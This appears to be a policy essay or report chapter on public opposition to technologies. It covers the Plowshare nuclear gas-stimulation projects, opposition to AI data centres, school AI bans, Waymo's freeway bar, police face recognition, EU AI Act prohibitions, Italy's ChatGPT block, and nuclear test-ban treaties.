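Columbia Gas wanted to store natural gas near its customers. In 1967 it proposed exploding a 24-kiloton nuclear device about 1,000 metres beneath a state forest in central Pennsylvania and storing the gas in the resulting chimney of broken rock. The plan, called Project Ketch, included 11 months for removing radioactive material from the chimney. In August the governor allowed preliminary work.

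The site was about 48 kilometres from State College, the home of Pennsylvania State University, and closer to several other towns, though the AEC regarded it as a "hole in the map". According to Pell, local organisations spoke out against the project, and a county labour union gave officials a petition with 4,600 signatures. Residents founded a group called People Against Ketch, which printed pamphlets and took a convoy of cars to the site. In April 1968 about 400 people came to a public meeting at the university, where questions lasted more than three hours. In July, Columbia Gas withdrew its application to lease the land.

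Project Ketch offered little to the people it might harm. A local newspaper reported that it would employ two to four men if it succeeded. Columbia Gas also had little to gain, and so had no good reason to endure a long fight. The company estimated that a $6 million investment would take 35 years to break even and would save $684,000 compared with conventional storage.

Opponents also had an unusually good way to block the project, since the state owned the land and could refuse a lease or stop it at any time. Because 1968 was an election year, politicians who might have ignored a technical dispute had to consider thousands of voters. The coal industry, which competed with gas, also opposed the project.

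After Ketch lost its Pennsylvania site, Kentucky and West Virginia tried to attract the project, and Columbia Gas received many offers of other sites. In October the AEC told its staff not to visit any of them until after the presidential election. By 1970 the project was inactive. Protests clearly stopped the explosion in Pennsylvania, but they cannot fully explain why it never took place in a state that wanted it.

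### What the three gas wells cost

Gasbuggy took place in New Mexico in December 1967. The El Paso Natural Gas Company had first asked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory about the idea ten years earlier, and it now paid for the project with the help of a large government subsidy. The laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program* reports that the 29-kiloton explosion raised gas production to between six and eight times its previous rate, so it had broken the rock as engineers intended. But the gas contained too much tritium, and El Paso never sold any of it.

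Companies paid more of the next two bills. At Rulison, in Colorado, the contract required industry to pay 90% of an expected $6.5 million. The Austral Oil Company spent nearly twice the original estimate. After the explosion in September 1969, the well produced almost 6 million cubic metres of gas in one month, worth roughly $36,000 at the average American wellhead price in 1970 of about 17 cents per thousand cubic feet.

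A later National Science Foundation study, described in Distillations, put the cost of Rulison at nearly $11 million and the value of its gas at no more than $1.5 million. Even if Austral had sold all the gas, it would have recovered about 14% of the cost.

Sources disagree about who rejected the gas. Pell writes that the AEC would not let Austral sell it. Distillations says officials declared the gas safe for homes, but that the public would not accept any trace of radioactivity. Both accounts could be true at different times, and either would have left Austral without customers.

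Rio Blanco, also in Colorado, was the last attempt. In May 1973 the AEC and the company CER Geonuclear set off three explosives of about 30 kilotons each, one above another in the same well. Industry paid 85% of the $8.9 million cost. Engineers expected the three cavities to join into one tall chimney, but the cavities remained separate and the well yielded little gas. Livermore describes the explosive as acceptably clean, presumably because it produced less tritium than the one at Gasbuggy. But the operators found caesium-137, and the discovery stopped the burning of gas at the well. In 1974 they also found strontium-90. Both can form from short-lived gases that escape before the molten rock hardens. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, refused to allow any sales of the gas.

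By 1974 the government and its partners had spent about $82 million on nuclear gas extraction. According to the Department of Energy's history, 25 years of production would have recovered only an estimated 15–40% of this. The World Nuclear Association claims that the wells produced enough gas to have been commercially viable without the tritium contamination. The costs at Rulison make that hard to believe, at least for the wells that companies actually drilled, which would have lost money even if the gas had been clean enough to sell.

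### Lawsuits in Colorado

Nearby landowners, an environmental coalition and the local district attorney sued over Rulison before the explosion, but the courts refused to stop the test. Opponents had less power here than in Pennsylvania partly because Austral already had a lease on the land and needed no approval from the state.

The plaintiffs then tried to stop the operators from burning off the gas. In *Crowther v. Seaborg* (1970), the federal district court in Colorado ruled that both the landowners and the environmental coalition had the right to sue. Government lawyers had argued that any danger to the plaintiffs was shared by other citizens. The judge thought that owning property near the site and facing a possible threat to health were enough to let them sue.

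The judge found the AEC's safety plans reasonable, so the plaintiffs lost on the main question and the operation went ahead. But according to *The Project Rulison Decision*, the court kept control of the case and ordered the AEC to give its monitoring data to the court and the state health department as soon as they were available.

### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in January 1970, gave opponents another way to intervene. It requires a federal agency to publish a statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency must describe the likely harm, discuss alternatives and invite public comments. Pell notes that many people consider the Chariot studies the first such statement, although they came before the law.

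Courts enforce the act, and a judge who finds the statement inadequate can halt the work until the agency produces a better one. The act does not allow opponents to forbid a project, and it does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. In the earlier formula, the requirement to prepare a statement raises K, the cost of seeking permission. It may also raise q, the chance of refusal, because opponents can use the agency's own figures to persuade other officials.

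At Rio Blanco, however, environmental groups decided not to sue under the act. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Rio Blanco Goes Ahead Despite Environmental Challenges* (1973) explains why. The AEC had answered two rounds of public comments in detail, so a judge might well have accepted its statement. The AEC also insisted that it was not committed to any later explosions, which made the whole programme hard to challenge. A lawsuit would also have needed many expensive experts.

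One reason critics let the test go ahead was that most of them expected it to fail. They thought a failed demonstration would do more to prevent hundreds of later explosions than stopping the first one in court. The test did fail, so letting it go ahead may have weakened the programme.

Another group did sue in state court. Colorado required a permit to put radioactive material into underground water, and a state commission had granted one. Three days before the explosion, the judge upheld the permit but ruled that an agreement between the state and the AEC gave the state authority over the project. The ruling on state authority surprised lawyers on both sides. It meant that future explosions might need the consent of officials in Colorado and other states with similar agreements, although the AEC could have changed its agreement to remove that power.

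### The Colorado vote of 1974

On 5 November 1974, Colorado voters amended the state constitution to restrict nuclear explosions. Ballotpedia's *Colorado 1974 ballot measures* gives the result as 399,818 to 291,284, or 58% to 42%.

The amendment, the Colorado Constitution's *Article 26 Nuclear Detonations* (1974), allows a detonation only if voters approve it before anyone places the explosive in the ground. A state official must also certify that there is enough money from outside state funds to compensate everyone who might foreseeably suffer damage. The developer's side must cover the damage even if nobody was careless.

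The second condition addresses the problem of firms that cannot pay by combining strict liability with proof that the money exists. The first condition was probably the greater obstacle. The AEC's plans for a commercial gas field in the area called for 60 to 300 explosions in the third phase alone, and voters could have stopped any of them.

The Colorado Legislative Council's *An Analysis of 1974 Ballot Proposals* (1974) summarized the arguments on both sides for voters. Supporters of the amendment said people could weigh risks and alternatives without understanding nuclear physics. Opponents replied that a developer would have to collect more than 50,000 signatures or persuade the legislature to hold a vote, and that this uncertainty would deter investors however safe the method became. They also asked why voters should single out nuclear explosions when strip mining might do more damage.

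The council warned that federal law might override the amendment. FindLaw's *Colorado Constitution of 1876 Art. XXVI, § 2. Election required* lists the rule as still in force in January 2025.

### Wagon Wheel: opponents go to Congress

The largest gas test, Project Wagon Wheel, would have been in Wyoming. El Paso planned to set off five 100-kiloton explosives in one well, about five minutes apart, so that the ground could settle between explosions and buildings would suffer less damage. If the test worked, the company hoped to be adding 50 such wells a year by 1981, which would have required 250 explosions a year.

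According to Beck and colleagues, the environmental statement helped local people organise. They read it, found it inadequate and formed the Wagon Wheel Information Committee. The Environmental Protection Agency also objected that the AEC had not explained how it would decide whether the test had succeeded, and it asked for more discussion of whether anyone could sell gas exposed to radiation.

A local straw poll held during an election showed overwhelming opposition. Committee members then went to Washington, where Wyoming's congressional delegation took up their case. Congress cut the money the AEC needed to test explosives that could survive earlier blasts in the same well. Without those Nevada tests, Wagon Wheel could not go ahead.

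This may be the best evidence that opposition stopped a gas project, because El Paso had shown serious interest in continuing by drilling a hole nearly 6 kilometres deep. But the programme's poor record must also have made the cut easier for Congress. Depending on when each member formed an opinion, the programme had either three disappointing wells or none that had sold gas.

### The case for continuing

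Plowshare's supporters had serious arguments. The United States was short of natural gas, which burns more cleanly than coal or oil. The AEC believed that nuclear explosives could make about 300 trillion cubic feet of gas recoverable in the Rocky Mountains, or 12 years of national consumption at the time. A Livermore paper, *The potential of plowshare for resource development*, found that gas wells, underground storage, shale oil and copper mining all looked economically attractive compared with conventional methods.

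The gas forecasts imply a profit. If 1,400 explosions, the highest number in the AEC's plans, had yielded a trillion cubic feet a year for 35 years, each would have released 25 billion cubic feet. At the 1973 price of about 22 cents per thousand cubic feet, that gas would have been worth $5.5 million, while Rio Blanco cost about $3 million per explosive. Companies would have waited decades for some of the money, but they might also have learned to drill and blast more cheaply. But Rulison, on the most generous estimate, had about $1.5 million worth of recoverable gas.

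The expected radiation doses were also small. The AEC predicted that burning gas at Rio Blanco would give local people less than 1% of the dose they received each year from natural sources. Teller complained that people feared even harmless amounts. Judging by the AEC's prediction, a single gas test was much less dangerous than its opponents often suggested. The danger from hundreds of explosions would have been harder to judge, and the AEC had weakened its credibility when Gnome, Sedan and Palanquin released more radioactivity than it had planned.

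Supporters also argued that companies would not have paid most of the cost if they had seen a better method. This is fair evidence that some companies believed in the technology. But the Environmental Law Reporter notes that the government had subsidised the early research and promoted the method heavily. One expert told a Senate subcommittee that he would give ten-to-one odds that conventional techniques would succeed.

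The main conventional technique was hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock by pumping in liquid at high pressure. Even the AEC admitted that a gas price high enough to make nuclear wells profitable would probably make large-scale fracturing profitable too. American gas prices rose about fivefold between 1974 and 1980, or about threefold after inflation. That increase might have borne out the more optimistic forecasts for nuclear wells, but it would have helped fracturing just as much.

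### What ended Plowshare

The government discontinued the Plowshare programme at the end of the 1975 financial year, according to the Department of Energy's history, but *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* gives 1977 as the official termination date. The first date probably marks the end of the main funding and the second the formal closure.

The Colorado vote came too late, on either date, to explain why Rio Blanco was the last explosion. The AEC had not requested money for further gas tests in its 1974 budget, which it prepared well before the vote. The amendment could have stopped a later revival of the tests in Colorado, but it did not cause the loss of funding.

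People involved in Plowshare gave different reasons for its failure. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* blames environmental concerns and opposition to nuclear energy. Livermore had designed many of the explosives, so it had some reason to prefer this explanation to one about poor results. Pell quotes a more balanced assessment from 1976, in which a representative of the agency that had inherited Plowshare said nuclear wells were "not commercially attractive" and public opinion was "downright hostile".

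Beck and colleagues report that local people and politicians in New Mexico received Gasbuggy well, whereas Rulison faced protests and lawsuits. Neither well sold any gas, so local opposition cannot explain the commercial failure on its own. It does explain why particular explosions did not happen, as in Pennsylvania, where the company withdrew within three months of the meeting at the university.

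Contamination frightened people near the wells and led regulators and gas customers to refuse the gas. Even without local protest, El Paso and Austral could not have sold it. If the gas had been clean, much of the opposition might have faded, but the wells would still have needed a higher gas price or a much better yield. To continue, the gas programme probably needed at least clean gas and one of those two improvements.

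Abandoning Ketch was restraint, though Columbia Gas gave up very little, and abandoning Chariot was mostly restraint too. The gas programme is harder to classify. Refusing to sell contaminated gas protected customers, which counts as restraint, but companies would probably have abandoned the method anyway because of its poor returns.

Hydraulic fracturing eventually did what nuclear explosives had been meant to do in gas wells. El Paso tried it in the unused Wagon Wheel well in 1974 and 1975 but found it unprofitable. The method later became much cheaper and more effective, and drillers returned to the same kinds of rock. By August 2009, according to the World Nuclear Association, there were 84 drilling permits within 5 kilometres of the site of the Rulison explosion.

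## Public opposition to AI systems and data centres

Columbia Gas gave up its Pennsylvania site for Project Ketch because the state could refuse a lease, and the Alaskan villagers who resisted Project Chariot were also defending a particular place. Opponents of AI have wide support in the polls, but most uses of AI involve no lease they could block and no particular place they could defend.

### What Americans tell pollsters

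Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of random samples of American adults. All five found more people negative than positive about AI. In the largest, run by the Pew Research Center in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Pew first asked, in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one.

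The share of people who are enthusiastic about AI depends heavily on the question asked. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% expected more good, almost four times the 9% that Pew found. But a majority, 55%, expected more harm.

Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In another poll that month, 64% of adults said AI is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), also from September, found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival, though about half of that 73% were only "somewhat" concerned.

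Respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer this way, and many of them use AI regularly. The polls are good evidence that a politician could restrict AI without offending most voters, but much weaker evidence about whether voters would accept higher prices or worse services as a result.

Unhappy voters also have no obvious party to support. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. Yet Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusts either party.

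### How opinion reaches a decision

Public dislike has not driven away AI companies' customers, so it matters mainly when it raises q, the chance of refusal in the earlier formula. No American agency has to approve a new AI model before its release, so q stays near zero for most models even when 64% of adults think development is too fast.

A data centre, by contrast, needs suitably zoned land, a large supply of electricity and often water and air permits. Many of the officials who grant these are accountable to local voters. Graziano (2026) reports in *Arizona county rejects proposed La Osa data center* that the supervisors of Pinal County, Arizona, voted 4–1 in August 2026 against rezoning land for a data centre; three votes against would have been enough to block it.

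Local hearings also give more weight to strong feelings than polls do. In one of the surveys that Roser compared, 17% of adults called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. A town of 10,000 adults with the same views would have 1,700 strong critics and 200 enthusiasts. If one in ten of each group came to a hearing, the board would face 170 opponents and 20 supporters.

### Counting the data centres that communities stopped

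*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) covers 46 American projects that developers cancelled, withdrew or put on hold between January 2024 and May 2026, mainly because of local opposition. Residents worried about water in nearly every case. Many also feared higher electricity bills, noise and the loss of farmland. Their most consistent complaint was secrecy, because developers often hid the data centre's future user behind a shell company and asked officials to sign non-disclosure agreements.

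Few of these complaints are about what AI does. A warehouse that used as much water and power might meet similar resistance. Refusing a data centre affects AI only if the computing capacity is not built somewhere else.

Published counts vary because they measure different things. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports a count of cancellations by Heatmap Pro, a research service. Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to these projects, also counts delays. Its figures for the first quarter of 2026 are from its own *Q1 2026* (2026), and its second-quarter figures are from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives third-quarter figures from the climate company Relae.

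| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Gutierrez | January 2024 to May 2026 | Cancelled, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| TechSpot | Second quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| McLaren | Third quarter of 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

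The figure of 16 leaves out delayed projects, so the fall from 75 does not show that opposition faded. Relae counted only seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025. The dollar values are also uncertain, because they are based on developers' announced plans, and some developers had no financing.

Local governments now refuse data centres more openly. In Gutierrez's study, 20 developers withdrew before a vote, while local governments formally denied seven projects and banned three through zoning. Withdrawals made up two-thirds of these 30 endings, but only five of 16 in the third quarter of 2026. The two sets of figures are roughly comparable because they come from the same company. Carbon Direct, which published Gutierrez's study, is now called Relae, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026).

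A formal refusal usually restricts a developer more than a withdrawal does. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew its application minutes before the decisive council vote in September 2025, which let it reapply after three months instead of the year required after a denial. Officials in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, voted 5–2 not to let the developer Balico withdraw its plan for a data centre and gas plant, and then rejected the plan 6–1.

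Approval did not always secure a project. The town council of Warrenton, Virginia, approved an Amazon data centre by one vote in 2023. Voters removed all four members who had supported it, the new council reversed the approval, and a court ruled the permit illegal.

### Whether the projects moved elsewhere

Tucson's Project Blue shows why counts of stopped projects can mislead. Gutierrez includes it among the 46 projects because in August 2025 the city council unanimously refused to annex the site, which would have given the data centre city water. Opposition led the developer to change the cooling system to use much less water, but the project continued on the same land under the county's authority. By July 2026 crews were working there, and a local company had stopped selling them water after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*).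 The developer now aims to finish in 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

There is no complete public record of what happened to refused projects. The best evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, whose analysts check permits and satellite images site by site. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports how much the firm's forecasts of capacity at the end of 2026 changed over six months. The forecast for capacity that the largest cloud companies build for themselves moved by only about 1%, and the forecast for capacity that other firms build and rent out moved by less than 5%. Most cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no agreement for a grid connection. Experienced developers hold land in several places, and when one community resists, they often move the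 project to another site or submit a revised design.

Having several sites reverses the arithmetic of veto points. A project that needs three consents can fail at any of them. A developer with five possible sites fails only if all five communities refuse. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of that is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

If the chance of refusal rises to 80%, the developer fails 33% of the time. Opposition may therefore have little effect on total capacity for years, then a large effect once most suitable places refuse.

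Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local governments that paused data centres before anyone had applied to build one. Superior, Wisconsin, did so after Google proposed a $2 billion project across the state line in Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium until 2031 because its water supply is limited.

Voters went further in the November elections, favouring limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones, though nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Campaigners tend to seek votes where they expect to win, so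 the 40 victories exaggerate how uniform opinion is. Knuhtsen and colleagues published their forecast in June, before these votes and the third-quarter refusals, and it may since have changed.

A statewide rule removes many alternative sites at once, though developers can still build in other states. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. It would have stopped little, since Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 megawatts planned there. New York's pause is more substantial. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul suspended state environmental permits for a year for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to Linklaters (2026). The order exempts applications that officials had already accepted as complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York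 becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

Delay may matter more than refusal for the largest projects. Oracle's planned campus in southern New Mexico needed a gas pipeline and permission for its own power plant. Regulators received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing, the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal staff objected that a historic-preservation approval was missing. Knuhtsen and colleagues pushed back their estimate of the site's first power from 2027 to 2029. AI companies replace their models several times a year, so a two-year delay is a serious loss even if the campus eventually opens.

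A town that refuses a data centre also gives up tax revenue and jobs, and in Arizona it may have to compensate landowners whose property loses value because of new land-use rules. One company sued the town of Marana for $350 million over such a loss and offered to drop the case if the town exempted its land from rezoning. Cree (2026) reports in *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception* that the council postponed its vote on the exemption. The threat of damages weakens a restriction in this case, although it creates restrictions in the lawsuits against chatbot companies.

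### Schools in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted generative AI. New York City barred elementary and middle school students from using it, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Parent groups in both cities had been campaigning against screens and AI in classrooms. Each group needed to persuade only its own district, because districts decide what software their schools use.

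The districts gave up few benefits that they could be sure of. A Stanford review, later described in Education Week, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This evidence is stronger support for limiting the use of AI to finish assignments than for banning AI tutoring. But a complete ban is easier to enforce, and a district can return to ordinary teaching at no extra cost.

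New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, but it dropped that policy four months later, when the chancellor said it had overlooked the technology's potential. It is too early to tell whether the new restrictions will last longer. They also do not apply at home, where a student can still ask a chatbot to write an essay. Teachers can respond by setting more work in class, but the district cannot decide whether families use chatbots.

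### Waymo on California's freeways

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, acting much faster than any town that stopped a data centre. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

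In 2023, San Francisco's fire and transport officials objected to driverless taxis that blocked emergency vehicles, and protesters disabled cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Neither group could veto the taxis because the state controls the permits, and California's utilities commission let Waymo and Cruise expand despite the opposition.

The difficulty is that Waymo's cars seem much safer than human drivers. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If that figure held on freeways, then for every 100 injury crashes that human drivers would have over some distance, Waymo's cars would have 18. Moving all those trips into ordinary cars would cause 82 more crashes. Compared with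 human drivers, Waymo would have to do

1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6 times

worse on freeways than in its overall record before the bar prevented any injury crashes.

But most of those miles were on city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. There are also too few miles to establish how often its cars kill people. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so on average they would cause only about three over that distance. A car that drives into a construction zone at freeway speed might kill several workers at once, and an average over ordinary trips would not reflect this danger.

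The state could reasonably pause Waymo's freeway driving while the company fixed a known fault. The longer the pause lasts, the more its harm depends on the injuries human drivers cause in the meantime. The public is less likely to blame officials for those injuries than for a robotaxi in a closed lane. The pause has lasted less than a month, and Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week elsewhere.

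### Police face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition. Boston, Minneapolis, Portland and more than a dozen other places followed. Civil-liberties groups objected that the software would let police track people everywhere and that it misidentified some groups more often than others. A 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, found that many systems falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. City councils could act on these objections because they set the rules for their own police.

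Several places soon loosened their bans on face recognition. New Orleans prohibited it in December 2020, then in July 2022 allowed police to use it to investigate violent crimes. Virginia largely stopped local police from using it in 2021 and permitted it again, with conditions, a year later. Violent crime had risen in the meantime, so officials faced victims who wanted arrests as well as residents who feared surveillance. As the software improved, the objection that it made errors also weakened, but the objection that it enabled tracking did not, because more accurate software makes tracking easier.

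Bans on police use of facial recognition were hard to enforce even where they stayed in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A year later it found that a private camera network in New Orleans had been sending officers live facial recognition alerts, which the city's rules did not allow. Residents usually cannot tell when police run a search, whereas they can see a data centre being built.

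Some companies voluntarily limited their sales. Amazon paused selling face recognition software to police in 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Police departments could still buy similar software from other suppliers.

### Uses that the European Union prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm, score citizens on their social behaviour, or predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. It also bans using AI to collect face images indiscriminately from the internet for recognition databases, or to infer people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

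Digital-rights groups and many members of the European Parliament also wanted a complete ban on live face recognition by police in public places. National governments had to approve the law and wanted police to keep the technology, so the compromise prohibits the practice but lets member states authorise it to find missing people, prevent an imminent attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. By contrast, legislators faced little opposition to banning emotion recognition in offices because it had few powerful defenders.

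Legislators have since tightened some parts of the EU's AI Act and delayed others. In early 2026 users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused an outcry by making sexualised images of real people. In May negotiators agreed to prohibit AI systems that produce such images without consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. The same package postponed the act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies had lobbied for more time, but few would publicly defend the images.

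Other countries also tend to regulate what people do with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer of frontier AI. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities. Only 22% of all the provisions examined, including those on testing and incident reporting, were in binding law.

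The difference affects when a government can act. A rule against using AI to plan a cyberattack applies once somebody tries it, while a rule against releasing models that can carry out such an attack applies before anyone is harmed. To enforce the second rule, a regulator must be able to test models for that ability and refuse their release. Schwab and colleagues found that none of these jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. Most developers are also abroad, so a local regulator has little power over how they train their models.

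Laws that prohibit conduct have advantages too. They leave legitimate uses alone, and governments can enforce them against local employers, police forces and companies, though they work poorly against anonymous users of open-weight models. Public pressure for such laws also tends to follow harms that people have already seen, as it did with Grok. Opponents of a capability that a future model might have cannot yet point to anyone it has harmed.

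### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The regulator saw no legal basis for using so much of it to train ChatGPT, and criticised the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age question at sign-up.

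In Italy, a single regulator could block ChatGPT, and did so within months of its launch. But ChatGPT had no physical site there, its harms were hard for most users to notice, and many users wanted it back. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet blocks increased at the same time. OpenAI could also satisfy the regulator easily, since the changes it made did not require a new model. The block therefore served as a way to bargain over conditions, and there is little sign that the regulator wanted it to be permanent.

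### When opposition is effective

Four features recur in the cases where opponents got their way:

| Case | Visible site | Local harm | Single permit | Easy alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in one town | Yes | Water use, noise, possibly higher bills | Often a rezoning vote | Another town |
| AI in classrooms | Yes | Possible harm to pupils' learning | School district | Ordinary teaching |
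| Waymo on freeways | Yes | Danger to road workers and drivers | State permit | City streets or human drivers |
| Police face recognition | No | Wrongful arrests, which are rare but serious | City council | Slower detective work |
| ChatGPT in Italy | No | Hard for users to notice | Data regulator | Few comparable products in 2023 |

A **single permit** seems closest to a necessary condition, because opponents can stop a project only if somebody has the power to refuse it. The Italian case suggests that a permit requirement alone does not make a refusal last. A **visible site** helps people notice the project and check that a ban is working, which opponents of face recognition struggled to do. A **local harm** gives residents a reason to attend hearings, while most of the benefits of a data centre go to customers elsewhere. Harvard's cancelled geoengineering flight also had a particular launch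 site and a host that could refuse it. Harrison judged the effect of protest in that case to be among the largest in his survey.

An easy alternative makes refusal more likely, but the effect of refusing depends on who has the alternative. A school that returns to ordinary teaching uses less AI, whereas a developer that moves a data centre to the next county may supply as much computing as before. Opponents of data centres have won many votes partly because each refusal does the industry so little harm, and they may find later votes harder to win if developers run out of other sites.

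People cannot see a frontier model's release as they can see a building, its harms may occur anywhere, and in most countries the developer needs nobody's permission. Opponents can target models indirectly by opposing the data centres that train and run them, but a town that refuses a data centre has no say over what the models do. Residents who want to stop a particular use of AI will usually have more success appealing to the school, police force or regulator that controls that use.

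## Treaties: test bans and the end of peaceful nuclear explosions

A treaty can bind several countries at once, whereas a town or a regulator can refuse a project only within its own territory. Four treaties affected peaceful nuclear explosions: the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a Soviet-American treaty of 1976 and the comprehensive test ban of 1996. Comparing the two superpowers helps in judging how much these treaties mattered. Both signed the 1963 treaty, but the Soviet Union carried out its last civil explosion in 1988, fifteen years after the last American one.

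### Telling a civil explosive from a weapon

A nuclear explosive built to dig a canal can also destroy a city. According to the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty*, there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of civil nuclear explosives and that of nuclear weapons.

Anyone who sets off a civil nuclear explosive also learns about weapons. Designers predict how powerful a new device will be, then compare the prediction with the result. The strength of the blast or an analysis of microscopic debris can confirm that an idea worked, even without instruments beside the explosive. Excavation made this problem worse because canal builders needed explosives that produced less fallout. These drew more of their energy from fusion and less from fission, and learning to make them also helps weapon designers.

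*The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) describes how American weapons laboratories responded in 1958, when negotiators in Geneva began discussing a ban on weapons tests. The laboratories looked for a way to allow peaceful nuclear explosions without letting countries use them to test weapons, but every option had a drawback. If each country used its own explosives while foreigners watched, the observers could not be sure that it had learned nothing about weapons. Countries could instead put explosives into an international store before the ban began, or use only each other's. This would prevent tests of secret new designs, but engineers would have to dig with old explosives that produced too much fallout. Foreign experts could also open each device and study the drawings, but the owner would then give away its secrets.

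Soviet delegates at first rejected any exception for civil explosions, which they saw as a way of legalising weapons tests. In December 1958 their foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to allow them if both sides carried out the same number and could examine each other's devices inside and out. The Soviet Union had no civil programme yet, so requiring equal numbers would have given it a veto over American projects. In March 1961 the United States accepted full inspection of the devices. It never had to show its designs, because the Soviet Union resumed weapons tests that August and the conference ended the following January.

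### The 1963 ban on fallout that crosses borders

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban in August 1963. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, civil or military, in the air, in space or under water. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that conducts them. The first American draft would have allowed civil explosions that the parties unanimously approved, but the Americans dropped this exception after Soviet negotiators objected. France and China never signed, according to the online summary *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

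The treaty hardly affected the deeply buried gas-well explosions, but it was a problem for explosions meant to dig large craters, which always released some radioactive dust. Accounts differ on how much dust the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) thought the treaty allowed. Nordyke quotes a strict standard, under which a cratering explosion was legal only if other countries could not find enough debris to trace it to a recent test. Pell describes a looser one, under which only radioactivity above international safety standards would violate the treaty. Instruments can detect radioactive dust at levels far too low to hurt anyone, and the strict standard gets harder to meet as they improve.

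The AEC's most ambitious plan was a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told senators in 1963 that digging such a canal through a small country with nuclear explosives would require renegotiating the treaty. Congress nevertheless authorised $17.5 million the following year for a commission to study possible canals, including ones dug with nuclear explosives. The study mapped where fallout might drift and found that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. Meanwhile, the AEC ran nine tests to develop an explosive that would release less fission debris than a 20-ton fission bomb.

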